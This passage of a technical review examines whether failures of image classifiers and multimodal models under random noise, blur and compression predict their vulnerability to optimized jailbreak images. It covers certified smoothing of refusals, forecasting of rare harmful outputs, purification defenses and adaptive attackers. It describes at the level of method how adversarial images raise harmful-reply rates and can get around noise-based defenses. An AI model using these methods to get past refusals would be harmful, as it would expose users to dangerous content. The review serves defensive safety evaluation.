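Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only m randomly chosen directions out of n. They found that this attacker needs a change about √(n/m) times as large as the smallest one that works when all directions are available. An attacker limited to 1 percent of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as large.

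### Curved boundaries

Real decision boundaries curve, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1 percent of the time, then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction, but some images differed from it substantially. In one example, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the search found one at 0.159. In another, the formula predicted a particular wrong label at 0.246, but the search found that label at 0.189 and a different wrong label at 0.024.

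For noisy images there is a theorem that holds for any boundary, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Its name comes from an old problem about which shape encloses a given area with the least fence (a circle). The Gaussian version fixes the probability μ that a noisy image lands in the failure set and asks which shape leaves the fewest noisy images close to a failure. The answer is a region with a flat boundary. A curved or scattered failure set with the same μ has at least as many noisy images nearby. In symbols, for any distance r,

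P(a noisy image is within r of a failure) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ)

The right-hand side equals one half when r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same distance as before, so at least half of all noisy images lie within that distance of a failure. If σ = 0.1 and the model fails on only 1 percent of noisy images, at least half of them are within 0.23 of a failure and at least 99 percent are within 0.47.

The theorem holds regardless of how the model works or was trained. Ford and colleagues estimated how far failures lie from noisy images for five classifiers and found the distances already close to the maximum the theorem allows. For models like these, failures can move much further from noisy images only if the models fail less often under noise.

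The theorem does not cover the clean image. Suppose a model fails only when the noise vector is longer than 38.96. In so many dimensions the length hardly varies (its standard deviation is about 0.07), so about 1 percent of noisy copies exceed that length. Most noisy copies are then very close to a failure, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is about 39 away from one. A real model is unlikely to behave like this, and Ford and colleagues' measurements suggest that ordinary classifiers don't. For clean images, the formula is therefore an unproven approximation, though experiments support it.

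### What a clean test record rules out

When a model fails under random noise, many noisy images must be close to images that make it fail. A run of tests without a failure shows much less, because after N such tests the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95 percent confidence. For 1,000 tests with noise of σ = 0.1, that limit is 0.3 percent, so a flat boundary between safe behavior and failure could be as close as 0.27 to the original image. A million tests without a failure would raise that minimum distance only to 0.45.

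If the boundary curves, the tests don't guarantee even that much. A pocket of failures right next to the image can take up so little of the space that random noise almost never lands in it. The speech results for Qwen2-Audio fit this pattern, with no harmful answers counted under random noise and many under optimized noise.

The theorem also shows only that nearby failures exist, not how to find them. Finding one is much easier for an attacker who can inspect the model's internals than for one who sees only its replies.

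### Defining a failure of refusal

A classifier gives one label per image, so each image is either a failure or not. A multimodal model's replies to the same input can vary. One way to handle this is to fix the typed request and let h(x) be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer when the image is x. The failure set is then every image for which h(x) is at least some threshold τ:

E = all images x with h(x) ≥ τ

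The theorem applies to this set for any τ, but μ is now the share of noisy images in E, not the harmful-response rate. A rate of 1 percent could mean that 1 percent of noisy images always produce a harmful response, or that every noisy image does so 1 percent of the time. With τ at one half, E contains 1 percent of noisy images in the first case and none in the second. In the second case an attacker doesn't need a special image, since repeating the request would eventually work.

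It is still possible to get a bound from the average alone. Let A be the harmful-response rate across noisy images. Images in E contribute at most 1 each to this average and the others less than τ, so A ≤ μ + (1 − μ)τ, which gives

μ ≥ (A − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

If A is 2 percent and τ is 1 percent, μ is at least 1 percent. With σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images are then within 0.23 of an image that draws a harmful answer at least 1 percent of the time. This result applies to refusals, but it is much weaker than finding an image that always draws a harmful answer. Researchers could get a stronger result by sampling several replies to each noisy image and estimating h(x) directly.

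The judge's mistakes also matter. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, give a correction for a judge that is wrong with probability e in both directions. If q is the share of replies with a given verdict, the true share is

p = (q − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

If a judge with a 2 percent error rate flags 2 percent of replies as harmful, the true rate could be zero, so the test would not be evidence of nearby failures.

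### A guarantee for a majority vote

Seferis and colleagues use the same mathematics to build a defense. Their system makes many noisy copies of the image, collects a reply to each with the typed request unchanged, and has a judge label every reply. If a share p of the replies is harmless, and p is more than half, the majority verdict stays harmless for every change to the original image shorter than

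R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 99 percent, R is 1.16. This guarantee covers the clean image because averaging over noise smooths out any sharp corners in the boundary. But it applies only to the vote, and a single reply to a single image can still be harmful. To benefit from the guarantee, a product would have to refuse or answer according to the vote.

They tested the method on LLaVA-1.6 with harmful typed requests. The number of noisy copies limits the guarantee for the same reason that the number of clean test records does. If all 100 copies get harmless replies, the true share of harmless replies could still be as low as 93 percent at the confidence level they chose, which gives a radius of about 0.75. With 10,000 copies, the radius could reach 1.6. In their experiments, 100 copies gave about half the radius of 10,000 on average and took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors. One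 of the requests they plotted got no guarantee because most replies to it were harmful.

Seferis and colleagues show that ignoring the judge's errors only makes the guarantee more cautious, but this depends on the errors being equally likely in both directions. Suppose 90 percent of replies are harmless and the judge misses half of the harmful ones. The measured share of harmless replies is then 95 percent, and the calculated radius is 0.82 instead of 0.64.

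Noise with σ = 0.5 also hides most of a photograph's content. That doesn't matter for a typed request with an unrelated picture. If the request were printed in the picture, however, the noisy copies might be illegible, and the system could get a large guarantee simply because the model couldn't read the request.

### Blur, low light and compression

The theorem requires random Gaussian noise. A given amount of defocus always turns a photograph into the same blurred photograph, so there is no random spread to which the theorem could apply. The same is true of JPEG compression at a given setting. Researchers could add Gaussian noise to the blurred photograph and apply the theorem to the noisy copies, but this would measure how the model handles noise on top of blur.

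Low light is a partial exception, because the noise it adds is random and nearly Gaussian when each pixel collects plenty of photons. The noise's strength varies between pixels, so the distance has to be measured relative to the noise in each one. But a dark photograph also has less contrast, which the theorem can't account for.

### Experiments on image classifiers

If a classifier's errors on noisy images are correlated with its errors on images very close to the original, training it to resist attacks should also make it more accurate on noisy images. Researchers tested this mainly between 2019 and 2022, on networks far smaller than current multimodal models, and none of the experiments involved refusals. They usually compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered by an attack.

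Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained networks to sort animal photographs into five groups, then divided each network's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones. Over ten common perturbations, this ratio averaged 0.85 with ordinary training and 0.84 or 0.85 with four kinds of adversarial training.

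That average combines large changes in opposite directions, so "independent" is a poor description of these results. Adversarial training raised the score for Gaussian noise from 0.81 to between 0.91 and 0.96, and the score for blur from 0.78 to at least 0.91. It lowered the score for reduced contrast from 0.87 to between 0.73 and 0.78, and lowered the scores for brightness and shifted images by less.

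It better describes what happened in the other direction. Training on all ten perturbations raised the average score to 0.97 but gave essentially no protection against attacks. Part of the reason may be that the direct attacks were so strong that both networks scored close to zero, which would hide a modest improvement. Rusak and colleagues used attacks 5 to 50 times weaker and found that training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy from 18 to 28 percent. But attack strength can't be the whole explanation, because Laugros and colleagues also saw no gain against attacks designed on a different network, where scores were well above zero.

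Ford and colleagues found the same split between corruptions. This table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the Hendrycks and Dietterich benchmark with very small images:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
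| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Average of all corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% |

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, offer an explanation based on spatial frequency, meaning how quickly brightness changes across an image. Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, which is high in frequency, while fog and low contrast mostly affect broad areas of light and dark. Adversarial training and training on noise both make a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, so it performs better when the detail is damaged and worse when the broad patterns are. But the explanation has gaps, since training a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog reduced its accuracy in the thickest fog from 74 to 46 percent.

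The choice of summary metric can reverse the conclusion. In Yin and colleagues' results, adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 77 to 81 percent, but mean corruption error worsened from 100 to 108. This metric divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error, so it gives a lot of weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handled well. For brightness, error rose from 5 to 13 percent, a ratio of 2.6.

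### Why later studies found trade-offs

On larger images, Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy under corruption from 39.2 to 29.1 percent. Much of this is a general loss of accuracy, since the adversarially trained network classified only about 60 percent of clean images correctly, against about 75 percent for the ordinary one. Accuracy on the noise corruptions also appears to have fallen, from about 27 to 18 percent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is uninformative once a model fails on more than half of the noisy images.

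The strength of adversarial training matters too. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) got 74.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with ordinary training. Adversarial training with very small perturbations raised it to 82.7 percent, but the usual strength, eight times larger, lowered it to 73.8 percent. On larger images, even the best setting they found gained less than a percentage point. Studies that used ready-made networks trained at the usual strength could therefore easily find that adversarial training had no benefit or did harm.

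In theory, a network that resists small changes to a clean image won't necessarily do better under heavier noise. Ford and colleagues examined an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits that resisted small attacks but got 78 percent of noisy digits right, compared with 97 percent for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to turn each pixel black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. Its decision boundary was far from flat, so the distance formula didn't apply.

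Adversarial training can also make classifiers less robust to changes other than noise and blur. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarially trained classifiers rely more on backgrounds. Using both the object and the background is a sensible defense because an attacker has to spread a limited budget over more features, but the classifier then does worse when a familiar object appears somewhere unusual. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports exceptions to this kind of trade-off when the attack budget is smaller.

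The studies that found independence, links and trade-offs can therefore all be right about what they measured. The theorem links failures under Gaussian noise to failures near noisy images. It doesn't predict the average failure rate across fog, blur and contrast changes, which depends on the corruptions a benchmark includes. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) found that training on one kind of noise or blur often helps with others, but not with every corruption. Three of four networks designed to do well on ImageNet-C did worse than an ordinary network when a square covered part of the image.

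A model can also score well on corrupted images and have almost no resistance to attack. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a 2025 study of vision transformers, narrowing an internal layer reduced accuracy on corrupted images from 77.2 to 50.2 percent, and accuracy on clean images fell with it. Resistance to attack was low at every width. Choosing the network with the best corruption score would have meant choosing the most accurate one, but it would have been about as easy to attack as the rest.

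## Experiments that link random failures to optimized attacks

Repetition lies between a single bad photograph and a full search for the worst input. A user who gets a refusal can take another photograph, and a service with millions of users receives similar requests over and over. Suppose request i gets a harmful answer with probability p_i on each independent try. The expected share of requests that get at least one harmful answer in N tries is

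expected share = average over all requests of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N

The average failure rate per try doesn't determine the share of requests that fail at least once. For example, 100 requests could have an average failure rate of 1 percent in several ways. If every request fails 1 percent of the time, about 63 percent of them will fail at least once in 100 tries. If ten requests each fail 10 percent of the time and the rest never fail, about 10 percent will. If one request always fails and the rest never do, the share is 1 percent however many tries there are.

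For a given average failure rate, the share of requests that fail at least once is highest when all requests are equally likely to fail and lowest when a few always fail. An average of 1 percent is therefore consistent with anywhere from 1 to 63 percent of requests failing within 100 tries. Testing each request repeatedly narrows this range. After 50 tries each, about 40 of the 100 requests would have failed at least once in the first case, but about ten in the second.

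Retrying with a new photograph changes the noise and slightly changes the focus, and the model samples a new reply. Resending the same file changes only the reply, so it may not help if the failure depends on one particular noise pattern.

Random variation, repeated often enough, has broken safeguards in text, image and audio models.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, then release it to users who send far more. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from a small test how bad the rare failures will be after release. For each query, they measure the probability p that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behavior. If users send n queries once each, the chance of at least one failure is

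1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 63 percent. Testing 1,000 of them once each would have a 99 percent chance of finding no failures.

The method relies on the few queries with the highest p, which often carry most of the risk. It converts each p into a score, s = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores follow a straight line:

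log(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. If the worst query in 100 fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻³, the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from −4 to −3. On the fitted line, it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then fail about 0.6 percent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2 percent.

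They tested this with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was still about a factor of 50, because the forecasts that missed tended to be far off. The method underestimated the highest p 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This difference is important because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

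Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other harmful reply. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per query and searched them for a keyword that indicated a harmful reply. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether more than half of the replies to the worst query would contain the keyword.

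The forecasts assume that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. To meet this assumption for degraded photographs, a developer would need test images with the same kinds of damage as users' images, in the same proportions. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies would violate the assumption. The researchers extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, and all their tests used text.

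One of their experiments connects random sampling with a simple search. A tester with a fixed budget chose between a cheap model and an expensive one for generating attack queries. Forecasts from small samples identified the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the more frequent winner. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time. But this search only draws more samples and doesn't use the model's internals to look for rare inputs.

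### Turning an attack into ordinary noise

Wang and colleagues, who found that several models gave more toxic replies under Gaussian noise, also studied optimized attacks. Their defense, called purification, adds a little noise to the incoming image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. This tends to destroy the attacker's pattern while keeping the visible content.

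The original MiniGPT-4 gave toxic replies 34.8 percent of the time with a clean image and 44.1 percent with Gaussian noise. Adversarial images that changed pixel values by up to 16, 32 or 64 steps on the 0 to 255 scale raised the rate to 53.6, 59.4 and 67.2 percent. Brief purification lowered these rates to 45.0, 45.5 and 44.5 percent, close to the rate with random noise. It removed just under half of the increase caused by the weakest attack and 70 percent of the increase caused by the strongest. Purifying images that had only random noise left the rate almost unchanged, at 44.3 percent.

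Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that purification turns the adversarial pattern into something close to Gaussian noise. Part of their evidence, the distribution of the remaining pixel changes, is weak. They accept a kurtosis (a measure of how often extreme values occur) of up to 6, although a Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A carefully arranged pattern can also have the same distribution of pixel values as random noise, just as shuffling a photograph's pixels doesn't change how many of them are dark. Their better evidence is that purified images had vectors closer to those of images with Gaussian noise than attacked images did.

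If purification leaves something like random noise, a model trained to tolerate noise should handle what remains. This table gives the rates of toxic replies for the three noise-trained models, with slightly longer purification. The attack columns list the results for the three strengths, from weakest to strongest:

| Noise-trained model | Clean | Gaussian noise | Attack | Attack, then purification |
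|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 34.5% | 72.5, 70.6, 57.3% | 28.2, 33.4, 35.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.6% | 42.3% | 62.6, 62.5, 57.5% | 42.8, 44.1, 40.5% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0% | 16.5% | 47.4, 53.7, 60.2% | 15.8, 15.2, 10.6% |

Purification brought the rate back to within about 6 points of the clean rate in every case. The attack column is more relevant to whether random failures predict attacks, because Gaussian noise raised MiniGPT-4's rate by half a point while attacks raised it by 31 to 44 points. A developer who tested this model only with random noise would have concluded that it was very robust.

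Training on noise and safety examples helped only a little against attacks. It cut MiniGPT-4's toxic replies by 6 or 7 points on attacked images, compared with 19 points on clean ones. In InternVL2 and LLaVA, the attack allowed to change the image most did less damage than the one allowed to change it least. A perfect search would never do worse with a larger limit, because the smaller changes are still allowed. So the searches missed more damaging attacks, and the true worst case is worse than the table shows.

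Noise training and purification may also work separately rather than reinforcing each other, as the researchers suggest. At the middle attack strength, purification cut LLaVA's rate of toxic replies by about 19 points both after noise training (62.5 to 43.9 percent) and after ordinary safety training (70.4 to 51.1 percent). The noise-trained version's final rate was lower because its rate was already lower before purification.

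### Attackers who know about the defense

Wang and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the purification step. Such attackers could search for a change that still works after purification, so these results apply only to attackers who don't know about the step.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports a closer test with a simpler defense, which adds random noise to each image before the model processes it. Without a defense, the strongest attack reduced a standard LLaVA model's average accuracy on questions about images from 55 percent to zero. Added noise restored much of the lost performance and had little effect on clean images. It still helped a lot when the attacker expected noise and looked for a change that worked across many noisy copies. But the researchers say it does not protect against attackers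 who have full knowledge of the model and its defense.

Their measurements suggest that noise helps by moving an attacked image's vector partway back toward that of the clean original. In the standard model, the similarity between the two vectors rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as noise increased, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. In a model trained to resist attacks, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise had little to correct.

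These tests measured captions and answers to ordinary questions, so they don't show whether added noise restores refusals. Noise can also increase toxic replies, and a developer would need to measure any increase on clean images before using the defense.

### How compression erases optimized changes

Compression can also remove an optimized pattern, including one that makes a model refuse more often. Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMark*, add small optimized changes to photographs of people so that models won't reveal personal attributes such as age or race. The technique resembles an attack, but its purpose is to protect the person in the photograph. They put 400 direct questions about such attributes to LLaVA-1.5:

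| Photograph | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.8% |
| Protected | 72.7% |
| Protected, slightly reduced in size | 71.2% |
| Protected, mild JPEG compression | 44.8% |
| Protected, strong JPEG compression | 23.7% |

Under strong compression, the refusal rate fell to 33 percent of its protected level. After subtracting the 2.8 percent that the model refused anyway, about 30 percent of the protective effect remained. Much of a small pixel pattern is fine detail, which JPEG compression damages most. Compression should also weaken harmful patterns, and it did make adversarial images less effective in the earlier test on LLaVA-1.5. However, Xing and colleagues point out that standard methods can make such changes survive compression, so it is not a dependable defense.

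Ordinary damage to unprotected photographs had much smaller effects on LLaVA. It refused 3.5 percent of the questions when the photographs were blurred and 2.8 percent when they were pixelated. InternVL3's refusal rate rose from 53.7 percent to 58.8 percent with blur and to 68.9 percent with pixelation. Those increases may not reflect greater caution, because the researchers also counted abstentions such as "cannot determine" as refusals.

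Degradation can therefore weaken ordinary safety behavior but also disable a particular attack, as the MiniGPT-4 results show. Whether it seems to help or harm safety depends on the starting point.

### Do models that fail at random also fail under attack?

Even if random noise and attacks cause different failures, the models whose refusals are most affected by corruption might also be the most vulnerable to jailbreaks. None of the studies discussed here reports a correlation between the two across a set of models, although other studies may.

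*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language models on jailbreak images, on adversarial images that lead models to misidentify objects, and on images with severe zoom blur, noise or pixelation. But the corruption tests measured accuracy on ordinary questions, so they don't show whether corrupted images weaken refusal.

Even between the two kinds of attack, a model's results on one did not clearly predict its results on the other. CogVLM answered 86.5 percent of the questions about adversarial images correctly, slightly more than GPT-4V at 85.3 percent. But CogVLM gave harmful answers to jailbreak images 43 percent of the time, while GPT-4V never did. Across all ten models, higher accuracy on adversarial images tended to go with fewer harmful answers. The correlation, calculated from the paper's tables, is −0.52, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.87 to 0.16.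 Without LLaVA, the weakest model on adversarial images, it shrinks to −0.22.

The way Xu and colleagues chose their test images could also make weakness to adversarial images and weakness to corrupted images look more closely related than they are. They kept adversarial images that fooled certain stand-in models, and corrupted images that stand-ins of the same kind got wrong. A tested model that resembles the stand-ins could do badly on both tests for that reason alone.

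*PrivMark* allows a more direct comparison of random and optimized changes to images. The researchers optimized protective changes using LLaVA-1.5 and applied them to images shown to seven other models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They also tested random noise with the same maximum change per pixel. For each model, they measured how much each type of change reduced mentions of personal attributes in descriptions. The correlation between the two reductions is 0.72, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.95, again calculated from the published results.

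That result may not support prediction, because an optimized change also distorts the image in a general way, as random noise does. Some correlation is therefore likely even if optimization itself affects models quite differently. Subtracting the effect of random noise from that of the optimized change leaves the extra effect of optimization, which has a correlation of −0.14 with the effect of random noise. That is no sign of a link, but seven models are too few to settle the question. Results about mentioning someone's age also may not apply to explaining how to make a poison, which is a very different behavior.

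### A study that could answer the question

A proper test would need about 50 open models from many developers. About 30 would be enough to detect a fairly strong correlation of 0.5, but more are needed to rule out a weak one. Closely related versions of a model should count as less than one model each, because they share training data and are likely to share weaknesses.

Each model would receive the same harmful requests with clean images, ordinary corruptions at several severities, and attacks. Researchers would run a new attack for each model, with the same budget and amount of searching, because attacks copied from one model to another would partly measure how similar the two models are. For requests written in images, the analysis should use only those that the model can transcribe in both the clean and corrupted versions.

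The main result would be the correlation between the increase in harmful answers under corruption and the increase under attack. The researchers should control for accuracy on ordinary questions and the harmful-response rate, both measured on clean images. Without these controls, a correlation might show only that better models do better on everything. They should also report results separately for noise, blur and compression, since the theory gives a reason to expect a link only for noise.

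A weak correlation is informative only if the corruption scores are reliable. If half of the variation in those scores is measurement error, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.4. The researchers could check reliability by splitting the requests in half and seeing whether the models rank in the same order on both halves.

If the scores pass that check and the correlation is close to zero, the result would be evidence that corruption tests don't predict vulnerability to attack. With 50 independent models and two controls, the confidence interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.28. Corruption tests would account for less than a tenth of the variation between models in vulnerability to attack, too little to justify skipping the attack tests. A strong positive correlation would be more useful if it also predicted results for models from developers left out of the original analysis.
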